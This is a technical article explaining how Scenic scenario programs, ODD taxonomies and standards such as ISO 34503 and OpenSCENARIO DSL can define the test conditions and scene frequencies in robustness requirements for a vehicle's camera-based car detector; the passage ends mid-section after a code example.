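# Scenario programs as the definition of test conditions in robustness requirements for vehicle perception

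## What a robustness requirement must state and what a scenario program is

A robustness requirement for a vehicle's perception system states the conditions in which the system has to work and how often it may fail in them. The perception system is the part of an automated vehicle that uses sensor data, such as camera images, to detect, locate and classify the objects around it. How well it does this depends on the weather, the light, the road and the other traffic, so an accuracy figure means little unless the test conditions are described. Engineers can describe them in prose or use a collection of recorded images instead. They can also write a scenario program, a short computer program that generates random driving scenes and so defines a probability distribution over them. Scenic, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, first described in 2018, is a language for writing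 such programs.

### One requirement and its gaps

A modest requirement might read:

> A camera-based detector shall find a car 10 to 100 m ahead on two-lane roads, in dry weather and in rain, and shall miss it in at most 1% of scenes.

A detector is software that marks the objects in an image, typically with a box around each. Two engineers working from this requirement would probably build different test sets. "Rain" covers everything from drizzle to a cloudburst. "A car" could be a white saloon in the same lane or a dark van half hidden behind a lorry. The requirement doesn't mention lighting, so a strict reader will include night, while a supplier whose detector is weak at night will exclude it. The distances are ambiguous too, because a car 100 m away along a bend is closer in a straight line.

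The missing frequencies matter most, because 1% has to be 1% of something. Take a detector that misses 0.5% of cars in dry scenes and 3% in rainy ones (the figures are invented). If a share $r$ of the test scenes is rainy, the overall miss rate is

$$0.005\,(1-r) + 0.03\,r = 0.005 + 0.025\,r,$$

which stays within 1% only while $r \le 0.2$. With rain in one scene out of ten the detector passes, at 0.75%. With rain in every second scene it fails, at 1.75%. The detector is the same in both cases. Whoever picks $r$ decides the outcome, and the requirement gives no value for $r$. Distance works the same way, since a far car covers fewer pixels than a near one and a tester can make the average as easy or as hard as he likes.

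A usable requirement must therefore specify its perturbation space (the set of changes in conditions under which the system must behave correctly) and the weight of each part of that space.

### System, environment and specification

Formal methods is the field of computer science that tries to prove that systems meet mathematically stated requirements. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the field's standard way of dividing such a problem into three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and the specification, φ, which is the property that should hold. In slides from 2021, Seshia wrote the question as "does S ∥ E satisfy φ?", where ∥ stands for composition, meaning that the system and the environment run together. The answer is either yes, ideally with a proof, or no, with a counterexample.

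In the running example S is the detector, E is the world of two-lane roads in dry weather and rain, and φ is the limit on misses. A detector that looks at single images has no effect on the car in front of it, so the composition is simple: take a scene from E, produce the camera image, run S on it and see whether S found the car. The whole requirement then fits in one formula, where $e$ is a random scene from the distribution E:

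$$\Pr_{e \sim E}\,[\,S \text{ misses the car in } e\,] \le 0.01$$

φ may be the harder part. Seshia and colleagues question how anyone could specify a module that tells humans from other objects. They advise specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from every object, and accepting a merely "likely" specification for the learned component. That advice counts against a requirement on a detector alone, but a requirement on the whole vehicle must still be translated into requirements on its components. In *ScenicProver*, a tool for assembling safety arguments from tests and proofs, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) split such a requirement into one obligation for each part of the vehicle. In their example, regulators demand that a car with automatic emergency braking stay at least x metres behind the car ahead in at least y% of cases,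 with confidence z. The perception system must report the distance to within a given error, the controller must brake fully below a danger threshold, and the brakes must then slow the car by a given amount.

Vin and colleagues note that the controller's obligation may be provable outright because, unlike the perception system's, it does not depend on the environment. Their laser sensor has a guarantee only in air free of rain and snow, their radar has one only for cars of a certain width, and their camera has none. The regulators' "y% of cases" has a definite value only once someone has specified the possible cases and how likely each one is. In *ScenicProver*, a Scenic program specifies both.

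Simulation also removes part of the difficulty with φ, but there is no comparable shortcut for E. The program placed the car in the scene, so its presence and position are known. The requirement must still define what counts as finding the car, and a tolerance can do that.

Seshia and colleagues explain why by comparing traffic with systems where formal verification has already succeeded, such as device drivers and the protocols that keep a computer's memory caches consistent. Those systems have a well-defined interface with their environment, and an engineer who does not know how the environment will behave can use a model that allows everything it might do. The model will include some behaviour that cannot really occur, but this does no harm if the system copes with all of it. This approach does not work for traffic. In a city at rush hour, it may be impossible even to list the variables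 a model would need. If someone did list them, a model that allowed everything would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless in practice.

The second half of this argument applies to the detector. If the test conditions include every car in every position in every rain, they include a car the colour of wet asphalt, side-on, at 100 m, in the heaviest downpour physically possible. The detector will miss that car, and nobody will know whether the miss matters. A limit such as "at most 1% of scenes" also cannot be evaluated on a set of scenes without probabilities. Adding probabilities solves both problems, but someone must supply them.

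A distribution cannot cover a variable that its author never thought of. To address this problem, Seshia and colleagues proposed working out which assumptions about the environment are sufficient for φ and having the vehicle check on the road that these assumptions still hold. A scenario program can state such assumptions but cannot monitor them.

Much research on the robustness of neural networks defines the perturbation space by pixels. The network must give the same answer for an image $x$ and every image $x'$ in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small $\varepsilon$, written $\lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$. This definition is exact and short, and it needs no simulator. But rain changes many pixels at once by large amounts, so a rainy version of the image normally lies far outside the set, while almost everything inside the set is faint noise that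 no weather would produce. The alternative is to vary properties of the scene, such as the distance of the car, its colour, the height of the sun and the strength of the rain. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, but a few dozen may describe the scene behind it, and an engineer can read and object to each of them. The drawback is that something has to turn these numbers back into an image, and the result depends on how well it does so.

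### Scenes, simulators and a three-line program

A scene is one concrete arrangement of objects at one moment, including their properties and global conditions such as weather. A scenario is a scene together with rules for how the agents in it act over time. In one scenario, for example, the car ahead is 40 m away and brakes when a pedestrian steps out. The Scenic literature also uses "scenario" for the whole distribution. The ego vehicle is the one whose perception is under test. A simulator is software that takes the description of a scene, renders what the ego vehicle's sensors would receive and, if anything moves, computes what happens next. Some simulators, such as CARLA, are research tools, and others began as video games.

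The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a driving system. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) lists the usual components as road types, traffic, weather and light, and geographical limits. It describes the ODD as a filter that keeps irrelevant scenarios out of testing. For example, "two-lane roads, in dry weather and in rain" is part of an ODD. Several standards govern how to write an ODD, but a list of permitted conditions does not by itself specify how often any of them occurs.

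Probabilistic programming supplies the frequencies. In an ordinary program a variable has a value; in a probabilistic program it can have a distribution, and each run draws a value from it. Run the program once and the result is one scene. Run it ten thousand times and the result is a test set whose proportions follow, up to chance, from the text. The tutorial for Scenic has a complete example in three lines:

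```
from scenic.simulators.gta.model import Car
ego = new Car
new Car
```

The first line loads the class `Car` from a world model, which is a library of object classes, default values and map data for one domain or simulator (here, the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*). The second line creates the ego vehicle, and the third creates another car. One run might put the ego vehicle on a straight avenue with a small hatchback ahead of it in the same lane, seen from behind. The next might put it on a mountain road with a van in the oncoming lane, facing the camera.

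Almost all of this comes from the library. The definition of `Car` places each car at a uniformly random point on the road, turns it in the direction of traffic at that point, picks one of several car models and requires the car to be visible. An approver therefore needs to read the library definitions as well as the three lines, and to know the version of the language. According to the Scenic project's release notes, a program for Scenic 2.1 should run in 2.5 but not necessarily in 3.0. The same example in the 2019 paper lacks the word `new`.

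Nothing in the three lines holds the second car to a distance of 10 to 100 m. A different last line would do it:

```
new Car following roadDirection from ego for Range(10, 100)
```

The CARLA documentation uses the same construction to start one car 10 to 15 m behind another. This line specifies several things that the English requirement leaves open. The distance runs along the road, so it is no longer ambiguous on the bend. It runs from the centre of one car to the centre of the other, so for two cars 4.5 m long, "10 m ahead" leaves a gap of 5.5 m between the bumpers. `Range` makes every distance equally likely, so half the cars will be more than 55 m away, unless another condition in the program discards some of the runs. The program places the second car by following the direction of traffic from the ego vehicle's position, so that car will in effect always be in the same lane, and the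 test no longer covers the oncoming lane.

The author may or may not have wanted that. The English sentence would have hidden the choice, but a reviewer who knows what `following` does can find it in the program.

### Where Scenic comes from and what its authors claim for it

Scenic first appeared in a Berkeley technical report in April 2018. A paper at the programming languages conference PLDI followed a year later and dealt with single scenes. An extended version added behaviour over time, ways to combine programs, and a connection to VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for failures. It circulated from 2020 and was published in the journal *Machine Learning* as Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2023). The language is still in use. *VAST* (2026), a toolchain that connects Scenic to the driving software Autoware, calls it the most suitable mature language that can generate scenarios probabilistically,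 though this is a reason for choosing the tool and not the result of a comparison.

Its main intended use was generating data, since real images of rare events are slow and expensive to collect, while a program can produce any number of images with correct labels. But Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019), in *Scenic*, also claimed that a designer who models the system's environment in this way obtains "a specification of the distribution of environments" in which the system should work correctly with high probability. Combining the system with the scenario program gives a closed program, with no undefined inputs, about which one could potentially prove things. The scenario program is E in the terms used above. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, repeat the claim almost word for word and add that a very general program could describe a vehicle's entire ODD. They propose using such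 a program for falsification, the search for cases in which the system breaks its specification. As Vin and colleagues point out, finding counterexamples gives no guarantee about how often the system fails, so a requirement with "1%" in it needs the distribution as well as the search.

The experiments in the 2019 paper show that Scenic is good for evaluating, retraining and debugging a car detector called SqueezeDet, but they do not test the larger claim. One experiment is still relevant to requirements. The network, trained on images that a program captured periodically while driving at random in *Grand Theft Auto V*, did significantly worse on images in which one car partly covers another. Raising the share of such images in the training set, without enlarging the set, greatly improved performance on them and did not reduce performance on ordinary images. An average over generic scenes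 can hide this kind of weakness, so a requirement that doesn't mention overlapping cars, or gives them a tiny share, would not catch it.

A scenario program can define the test conditions in a requirement if it is precise enough that two laboratories with the same text would test the same thing, and if a reviewer can tell whether it covers what matters. The three-line example gives some reason to doubt that such programs are precise enough, since most of its meaning is defined in a library and the images come from a simulator. A reviewer who knows the language can see from the text that a lane is missing, but must also know the road to notice a missing kind of weather or a wrong frequency.

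## Choosing the conditions to describe and the language to describe them in

Standards bodies publish taxonomies, which list attributes for describing ODDs. A reviewer who checks a scenario program against one can more easily notice a missing kind of weather. The program's author can go through the taxonomy attribute by attribute and decide how the program handles each. The author should also record the reasons, because an approver cannot otherwise tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

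### From a taxonomy to program variables

PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), published by the British Standards Institution (BSI), sorts driving conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery covers roads, junctions and buildings. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself. The international standard that followed, ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (ISO, 2023), keeps the same groups. BSI then turned PAS 1883 into guidance on applying the ISO standard, *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025), and removed the content that the standard had superseded. A new requirement should therefore cite ISO 34503, with its year. The classes and units below come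 from the 2020 text of PAS 1883.

Test engineers also use layer models, which divide much the same material into roads, roadside structures, temporary changes to either, moving objects, the environment and digital information. The choice of list matters little as long as the author goes through all of it.

For each attribute, the engineer checks whether the requirement mentions it, then decides whether to vary it, fix it, or exclude some of its values. A varied attribute becomes a variable in the program, with a range and a unit. A fixed attribute has the same value in every scene, even though it differs on real roads. The engineer fixes an attribute either because it hardly affects the detector or because another requirement covers it. If some values are excluded, the vehicle must not drive itself in those conditions.

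If an ODD excludes a condition, someone or something has to recognise that condition on the road. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), from the British innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, proposes that a reasonable ODD for a vehicle that drives without a human fallback contains only conditions that one can predict before the vehicle commits to entering them. Under this test, an ODD can exclude night but not overtaking by other cars on a multi-lane road, since someone may overtake at any moment. By the same reasoning, a supplier whose detector is weak on dark vans can't exclude dark vans.

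The level of detail also matters, because under ISO 34503 naming a general attribute includes everything beneath it, mentioned or not. ISO gives the example of a system that can cope only with light rain, below 2.5 mm/h, whose ODD should therefore include that limit. The requirement in the running example specifies only "in rain". Under this rule, it covers every intensity up to and including what Khastgir classes as a cloudburst, above 100 mm/h, which the supplier probably did not intend.

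The table works through the running example. The decisions and their figures are invented.

| Attribute | In PAS 1883:2020 | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Listed, with lanes, edges and surface | Undivided two-lane asphalt roads; others excluded | The requirement names two-lane roads; "undivided" and "asphalt" are additions |
| Bends and slopes | Listed | Varied, as on the map | They move the car ahead away from the centre of the image |
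| Distance to the car ahead | Not listed; only density, volume and flow of traffic | Varied, 10–100 m along the lane | The requirement gives the range |
| Model and colour of that car | Type of road user listed, colour not | Varied | The vehicle cannot choose which cars it meets |
| Other vehicles | Listed as density | Varied, none to six | They can partly hide the car ahead |
| Rainfall | Listed, in mm/h | Varied, 0–50 mm/h; more excluded | "Rain" alone would include cloudbursts |
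| Water on the road | Wet road, standing water and flooding listed; reflections not | Varied, dry to wet; flooding excluded | A wet road mirrors lights and sky, and stays wet after the rain |
| Low sun | Height in degrees, and position in front, behind, left or right | Varied, 0–60° high, all directions | Glare and long shadows |
| Night | Listed, below 1 lx | Excluded | The requirement does not mention it; the vehicle will not drive itself at night |
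| Fog, smoke and dust | Listed | Excluded | A foggy day without rain could pass for "dry weather" |
| Dirt and drops on the lens | Not listed | Fixed: clean lens | The lens washer has its own requirement |

Several rows involve further decisions. For rainfall, Khastgir requires the specifier to state the time and area over which the intensity is averaged, because rain varies within seconds and tens of metres, and the rain at the car may be far heavier than the average. A limit of 50 mm/h from a rain gauge over one minute therefore differs from a limit of 50 mm/h averaged over a radar pixel, and both differ from a program variable that sets the rain in one scene to 50.

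Dusk falls between two rows of the table. PAS 1883 defines daytime as above 2,000 lx and night as below 1 lx, with a band of low ambient light in between. On a heavily overcast evening, the light can drop below 2,000 lx while the sun is still up, so a program that varies the sun's height from 0° upwards will enter this band even if its author meant to describe daytime. The author can set the limit by the sun's height, as the table does, or by the light level, but the two select different scenes.

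The 2020 taxonomy describes the vehicle's surroundings, so it leaves out lens dirt, which is a condition of the vehicle itself. ISO 34503 covers such internal conditions in an informative annex, as "operational design conditions", and an author who works only from the main list will miss them. It helps to make a second pass, tracing the light from the sun or a headlight to the other car, through the air, through the windscreen if the camera sits behind one, and through the lens to the chip, and asking at each stage what could change the image. This turns up reflections, spray and dirt without any taxonomy. Road data is needed to judge whether the finished list is long enough.

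DGITM's *ODD description elements* (2022), from the French transport ministry, found that national and international approaches to describing an operational design domain (ODD) agree mainly on the static parts, such as road geometry. They differ on whether visibility and traffic density define an ODD at all. A requirement for camera perception can hardly omit these conditions, so its author may have to add them where the vehicle's official ODD description leaves them out.

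### The ODD as a set

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives these terms a mathematical form. Each attribute $A_i$ has a data type $D_i$, the set of values it can take. The operational domain, or OD, is the set of all combinations:

$$\mathrm{OD} = D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_n$$

In his example, the road type can be motorway, regional or rural, and pedestrians are either present or absent. That makes six combinations. A statement compares one attribute with one value, and an ODD specification joins statements with "and" and "not". The ODD is the subset that satisfies the specification:

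$$\mathrm{ODD} = \{\, x \in \mathrm{OD} \mid \mathrm{Spec}(x) \text{ is true} \,\}$$

"On motorways, without pedestrians" allows only one of the six combinations. The conditions around the vehicle at any moment are one element of the OD, and monitoring the ODD means evaluating the specification on that element. This is one way to check assumptions on the road, as Seshia and colleagues asked for, but it works only for attributes the vehicle can measure.

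Shakeri objects to ISO 34503 calling its list an ODD taxonomy, because a list of possible attributes describes the OD, while the ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever its designers change a sensor. This distinction also explains the table, where everything in the first column except the lens comes from the OD and the third column produces the ODD.

A specification also needs a rule for attributes it doesn't mention. Shakeri adopts a permissive assumption, under which the system accepts all values of such an attribute. The opposite convention allows nothing that the specification does not list. ASAM, an association of car makers, suppliers and tool vendors that publishes standards for automotive development, planned for both conventions in its concept for OpenODD, a language for describing ODDs. In that concept, an empty ODD allows every condition in permissive mode and none in restrictive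 mode. The running requirement includes night under the permissive convention, but under the restrictive one it covers no lighting condition until someone adds one. A single word in the document's header stating the mode would have settled the dispute between the strict reader and the supplier. But ASAM points out that in permissive mode, an ODD that doesn't limit lane width implies that an ordinary car can drive in lanes 1.5 m wide.

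Formal notation doesn't prevent mistakes. Shakeri's English example allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h, but his formula has $A_3 < 60$, which excludes 60 itself, a harmless mismatch. The sample ODD in PAS 1883 contains a worse error. Read literally, it permits only curves with a radius below 1/500 m, or 2 mm. The limit was presumably meant to apply to curvature, the reciprocal of the radius, and to require a radius of at least 500 m. A human reader can easily miss this error, but a tool that generated roads from the text would expose it immediately.

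A set can express some relationships between attributes. Khastgir notes that a checklist may not capture a rule such as "motorways, but only when it isn't raining", and recommends text for such cases. In Shakeri's grammar, the rule is $\neg(\text{motorway} \wedge \text{rain})$. A set can also determine which scenes a scenario program can produce (its support), but not how often it produces them.

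Making every value in a permitted range equally likely can produce an unrealistic mix of weather, even though every scene lies within the ODD. If rainfall is drawn uniformly between 0 and 50 mm/h, 5% of the scenes have light rain (below 2.5 mm/h), 10% have moderate rain (2.5 to 7.6 mm/h), and 85% have heavy rain. Practically no scene is dry.

Getting the frequency of each attribute right is still not enough, because attributes depend on each other. Suppose the road is wet in 20% of scenes and the sun is low and straight ahead in 10%. The detector misses 20% of cars when both happen together and 0.5% otherwise (again, invented figures). If $q$ is the share of scenes with both, the overall miss rate is

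$$0.005\,(1-q) + 0.20\,q = 0.005 + 0.195\,q,$$

which meets the limit of 1% only while $q$ is at most about 2.6%. The two separate frequencies allow any $q$ from 0 to 10%. If wetness and low sun are independent, $q$ is 2% and the detector passes with 0.89%. In a region where showers tend to clear before sunset, $q$ might be 5%, and the detector fails with 1.475%. An author who writes two unrelated lines for wetness and sun has chosen independence, perhaps without noticing.

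The example also shows that frequencies depend on location. ISO 34503 separates the ODD, which describes what a system can handle, from the target operational domain, which describes where someone intends to use it. Either can be larger than the other. A car has the same ODD in Bergen and Seville, but it encounters rain more often in Bergen. A requirement that combines an ODD with a distribution should therefore name the region and period that the distribution represents. If the manufacturer later sells the car elsewhere, the ODD may still apply, but the 1% figure needs to be tested again.

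### Which language to write it in

Simulation engineers distinguish scenarios by level of detail. In ASAM's *Terms and definitions*, a functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, a logical scenario gives ranges for its parameters, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter one value. In the running example, the English requirement is a functional scenario, and the decisions in the table are close to a logical one. A scenario program adds probabilities. The available languages differ mostly in whether they include these probabilities.

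| Language | Probabilities | Behaviour over time | Status in late 2026 | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenic | Built in | Yes | Research language | "Misses at most 1% of scenes" |
| OpenSCENARIO DSL | Mostly through external functions | Yes | ASAM standard, version 2.2.0 | "Passes in every scenario that meets these constraints" |
| Paracosm | None | Yes, reactive | Research language | Tests spread across parameter ranges |
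| OpenODD | Planned as an optional extension | No | ASAM standard, version 1.0.0 | The limits of the ODD |

Scenic's *Distributions Reference* lists uniform and normal distributions, a normal distribution cut off at chosen limits, and uniform choice from a finite set. An author can write the weight of each condition next to the condition, where a reviewer will see it. For a requirement that includes a percentage, this matters more than the fact that no standards body maintains Scenic. The project also has working connections to simulators and to Autoware. A contract that refers to Scenic must name a version and include the libraries.

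OpenSCENARIO DSL has the stronger position in industry. In the language's concept paper, ASAM acknowledged taking examples of syntax from M-SDL, an earlier public-domain scenario language. There is little reason to use M-SDL in a new requirement. According to ASAM (2026), version 2.2.0 of OpenSCENARIO DSL was released on 19 March 2026 and is free to download. The language's backers include BMW, Bosch, Volvo, Siemens and MathWorks. The same scenario description can be used in simulation and on a test track, which helps an approver who wants to repeat a few of the tests with a real car. ASAM's *Introduction* (2026) lists auditors and regulators among the intended users.

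The language works by constraints. Its user states what must be true of a scenario, and a tool generates variants within those limits. This suits an obligation that holds for every permitted scenario, or one that lists combinations to test. It doesn't suit a percentage, because two tools may satisfy the same constraints with very different mixtures of scenes. ASAM states that the current version defines no built-in distribution function for parameter values and refers users to external methods. The annex ASAM's *Parameter distributions* shows how to add them. A distance between 10 and 100 m, written after its pattern, would be:

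```
keep(gap == random.uniform_distance_dist(min_value: 10m, max_value: 100m))
```

The function's name suggests a uniform distribution, but its definition is C++ code in another file, so anyone approving this line must read that file too. For example, the annex calls a normal distribution of speed with an expected value of 50 and a "variance" of 20, but declares the variance as a speed. A variance of speed has the unit of speed squared, so a reader cannot tell whether 20 is the variance or the standard deviation. If speeds are in km/h and 20 is the variance, about two thirds of the cars drive between 45.5 and 54.5 km/h. If 20 is the standard deviation, that range is 30 to 70 km/h. The annex does write a weighted choice between cars, trucks and motorcycles directly in the language, so readers can see simple proportions there. If a customer insists on OpenSCENARIO DSL, the requirement should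 include the source code of every external distribution in its normative text.

A related standard, OpenSCENARIO XML, does include probability distributions. ASAM's *Parameter value distribution file* explains that they are in a separate file that refers to the scenario. A manufacturer could therefore keep the scenario and change the distribution for each sales region. However, in an earlier edition of ASAM's *Parameter distributions*, the distribution only "hints" at how to vary a parameter across many test cases. That wording is too weak for a requirement, so a requirement that uses such a file should state that the distribution is binding.

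Paracosm describes the environment through reactive programs, in which objects respond to events such as an approaching car. It does not define a probability distribution over the results. A requirement to pass every case in a chosen set does not need one, and omitting it avoids inventing frequencies. However, the 1% in the running example is undefined without a distribution.

OpenODD has a different purpose, since an ODD contains no behaviour. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025, with representations in YAML (a plain-text data format), in tables and in OpenSCENARIO DSL. The concept for the language required every situation to be either inside or outside the ODD, and left probability to an optional extension. Yet the same concept lists a data scientist who needs to know how often a scenario occurs within the ODD to weight the test results.

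MOIA America, the Volkswagen group's autonomous-mobility affiliate, has begun using OpenODD, according to a report in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International on a talk by Volkswagen's Andreas Richter. Researchers have also translated YAML descriptions of ODDs into logical formulas that a solver can check.

For the running example, it is probably best to combine an OpenODD description, which sets the limits, with a Scenic program, which gives the arrangement of the cars and the weight of each condition. A script can then check that every scene from the program falls within the limits. The requirement must state which document prevails if the two conflict, as they will when someone changes one but not the other. Connected Places Catapult recommends tying every ODD description to a single version of its language and showing users any change of meaning when they move to a new version. The same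 rule makes sense for the scenario program and the taxonomy.

### Scenario descriptions in the standards

Under ISO 34503, the ODD is one input to scenario-based safety evaluation, the subject of a companion standard, ISO 34502. Developers must use the limits in the ODD to define test scenarios, and must compare those scenarios with the ODD to analyse how much of it they cover. These clauses do not prescribe a scenario language. The introduction to ISO 34503 mentions ASAM OpenODD, then in development, but as a format for the ODD, not for scenarios. A developer can therefore describe the tests with a scenario program, but must still supply the ODD and make the comparison.

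ISO also recommends testing beyond the ODD, both across its boundary and outside it, for example to check whether the system stays off when it should. Connected Places Catapult had proposed less, that regulators test a vehicle against the scenarios that match its ODD "and only these", though it expected that regulators might add demands outside the ODD. A program whose support lies entirely within the ODD cannot provide the tests ISO recommends. For rain above 50 mm/h, the author needs a second program with a different requirement, that the vehicle recognise that the rain is too heavy, whether or not the detector finds the car.

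ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from the limits of a system's performance rather than from a fault, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot see through spray. It defines a scenario as a description of how several scenes follow each other in time, with goals, actions and events. A scenario in this sense is one course of events, whereas a Scenic program defines a distribution over many. A requirement that cites both should define "scenario", because "1% of scenarios" could otherwise mean 1% of the entries in a library or 1% of the runs of a program. Compliance with ISO 34503 does not establish compliance with ISO 21448, with ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles or with the United Nations regulations on automated driving. An approver has to check what the current text of each requires about the conditions of use.

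## What distribution a Scenic program defines

Written for version 3 of Scenic, the running example might look like this:

```
param map = localPath('test_region.xodr')
model scenic.domains.driving.model

param weather = Discrete({'dry': 0.7, 'rain': 0.3})
param sunHeight = Range(0, 60)
weather = globalParameters.weather
gap = Range(10, 100)

twoLane = filter(lambda r: len(r.lanes) == 2, network.roads)
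street = Uniform(*twoLane)
lane = Uniform(*street.lanes)
ego = new Car on lane.centerline, with behavior FollowLaneBehavior
lead = new Car following roadDirection from ego for gap,
    facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection,
    with behavior FollowLaneBehavior
mutate lead by 0.2
require lead in street
```

The map and the weights are fictitious. For brevity, the program has two kinds of weather instead of rainfall from 0 to 50 mm/h, and it leaves out wet roads, the sun's direction and other traffic.

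### From the text to one scene

The first line names a map file, and the second loads a world model for driving, a library that Fremont and colleagues designed to work with several simulators. The library reads road networks from standard formats and supplies generic classes such as `Car`, along with the names `network`, `roadDirection` and `FollowLaneBehavior`. A separate library for each simulator supplies the rest.

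`param` sets a global parameter, a value that belongs to the whole scene. `Discrete` picks one of the listed values according to their weights. Unlike `Range`, `Uniform` picks from a list, so `Uniform(0, 60)` would put the sun either on the horizon or at 60°. Scenic's *Statements Reference* explains that global parameters have no meaning within the language. Scenic copies their values into the scene, and the simulator has to interpret them, for example by simulating rain when the value is "rain". A misspelt parameter name may therefore cause no error.

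A distribution yields a new value each time a run evaluates it, but a variable keeps the value it was assigned. The line `weather = globalParameters.weather` gives the value already drawn a second name for use in constraints. Repeating the `Discrete` expression would draw a second, independent value. The two values would differ in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of runs, and a constraint on rain would apply to a variable that does not affect the image.

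The program chooses a road in the same way as an example in Scenic's *Composing Scenarios*. The filter counts lanes, so it also accepts one-way streets with two lanes. `Uniform` then gives every road the same probability regardless of length, so a 50 m stub contributes as many scenes as 5 km of country road. A reviewer has to ask what "uniform" ranges over to notice this.

`on` places an object at a uniformly random point of a region, here the middle line of a lane. With `on street`, the region would be the whole road surface. On a 7 m wide road without shoulders, a 1.8 m wide car would then straddle the centre line in about 35% of scenes, because its centre can lie anywhere in a strip 5.2 m wide, and the car covers the line when its centre is in the middle 1.8 m of that strip.

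Phrases such as `following`, `facing` and `with` are specifiers. Each one sets one or more properties of the new object. Their order in the text doesn't matter, because Scenic works out the order of evaluation from the dependencies between properties. For example, the direction of traffic varies from place to place, so `facing ... relative to roadDirection` depends on the car's position. Scenic therefore evaluates `following`, which sets the position, first. `following` also provides an optional heading, which the explicit `facing` overrides. If two specifiers fix the same property, or if each needs the other's result, Scenic reports an error instead of running the ambiguous definition.

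If no specifier sets a property, it takes its default from the class. The program doesn't mention the model or colour of the car ahead, although the table of decisions lists both as varied. In the library that Fremont and colleagues wrote for *Grand Theft Auto V*, each car has one of 13 equally likely models and a colour drawn from statistics on real cars. Scenic evaluates the default separately for each car, so the colours of two cars are independent. Other libraries may have different defaults.

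`following` measures the gap along the direction of traffic, but only approximately. According to the formal appendix of the 2020 paper, Scenic moves along the road in a number of straight steps, each in the direction of traffic at the point where it begins. The number depends on the implementation, and the authors used four. For a gap of 100 m that makes four steps of 25 m. On a circular bend with a radius of 200 m, each step along the tangent leads a little outwards, and the car ends up at a radius of

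$$\sqrt{200^2 + 4 \times 25^2} \approx 206.2 \text{ m},$$

The lead car would be placed 6.2 m outside the line it should have followed and off a two-lane road. The last line of the program, `require lead in street`, would then discard the scene. The test would lack distant cars on such bends, although the engineer had decided to vary bends. With 20 steps the error shrinks to 1.2 m. An approver should ask what step length the version in use has, or plot a few hundred scenes on the map.

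`mutate` adds normally distributed noise to an object's position and heading. The standard deviations are 1 m and 5° by default, and the factor 0.2 reduces them to 0.2 m and 1°. A normal distribution is unbounded, so the distance can now fall slightly below 10 m or above 100 m, and strictly speaking the support contains every position that the constraints allow. The distribution also depends on whether Scenic checks the constraints before or after it adds the noise. Fremont and colleagues state in the main text of their paper that the noise comes first. Under the rules in their appendix, taken literally, Scenic tests the constraints written in the program while the program is running, adds the noise at the end, and then checks only the built-in constraints. The order hardly matters for noise of a few centimetres, but with the default of 1 m a car that passed `require lead in street` could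 end up on the verge.

The table also requires zero to six other vehicles, which is awkward to express in Scenic. Outside behaviours, a program cannot branch on a random value, so its main part creates the same number of objects in every run. An author can write seven programs and fix the share of each, or define several small scenarios and let Scenic choose among them. The second method needs careful weighting because some scenarios may be impossible in some places. Fremont and colleagues give the example of a driver who runs a red light, a jaywalker and a parked car, with weights 2, 1 and 1. The parked car needs a road with a shoulder, and where there is none, Scenic chooses between the other two. If half of the places have no shoulder, the parked car appears in 12.5% of cases instead of 25%.

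### Scene, policy and discarded runs

Formally, one run of a Scenic program produces a scenario, which consists of a scene and a policy. The scene assigns a value to every property of every object and to every global parameter. The policy maps the history of past scenes to the agents' next actions.

The program does not define trajectories, because the effect of braking depends on the simulator's physics. The starting scene is enough for a detector that looks at single images. But if the test team records its images ten seconds into a drive, the distance to the car ahead is no longer uniformly distributed between 10 and 100 m, and its distribution depends on the two behaviours and the simulator.

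A behaviour is a piece of code that runs alongside the simulation and issues actions at each time step. It can contain random draws, and their place in the code determines how often they occur. In one example from the 2020 paper, a driver picks once, at the start, how close a pedestrian may come before he brakes, but picks a new braking strength at every step. Moving one line of code would make him pick a new distance at every step too.

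Constraints turn this into a conditional distribution. Let $p(\omega)$ be the probability density of a run $\omega$ with all constraints ignored, and let $Z$ be the probability that a run satisfies them. The program then defines the distribution

$$p^*(\omega) = \begin{cases} p(\omega)/Z & \text{if } \omega \text{ satisfies every constraint,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For example, if $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, `require x > 0.5` makes it uniform between 0.5 and 1. The distribution is defined only if $Z$ is positive, so an author who wants a gap of exactly 20 m must write `gap = 20`, since the condition in `require gap == 20` has probability zero.

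Constraints can also apply to a whole simulation. Version 3 accepts any formula of linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. In `require A and always B`, A has to hold only at the first time step.

Temporal constraints are risky in a requirement, because Scenic discards any simulation that breaks one. Suppose the software under test drives the ego vehicle, and the scenario's author adds `require always (distance from ego to lead) > 5` to keep the traffic realistic. The constraint removes every run in which the software nearly hits the car ahead. The distribution of test cases then depends on the system under test, and Scenic discards more failures for a worse system. A library can introduce the same problem. In the 2020 paper, the example of `FollowLaneBehavior` has an invariant (a condition that must hold while the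 behaviour runs) that the car is on the road. By default, Scenic rejects a simulation that violates an invariant, so a run in which the ego vehicle swerves off the road may be missing from the results. A requirement on driving should put such conditions in the specification φ, where violations count as failures, and not in the scenario program.

### How a constraint changes other frequencies

An author may decide that a car far ahead in rain is an unfair test and add one line:

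```
require weather == 'dry' or gap < 30
```

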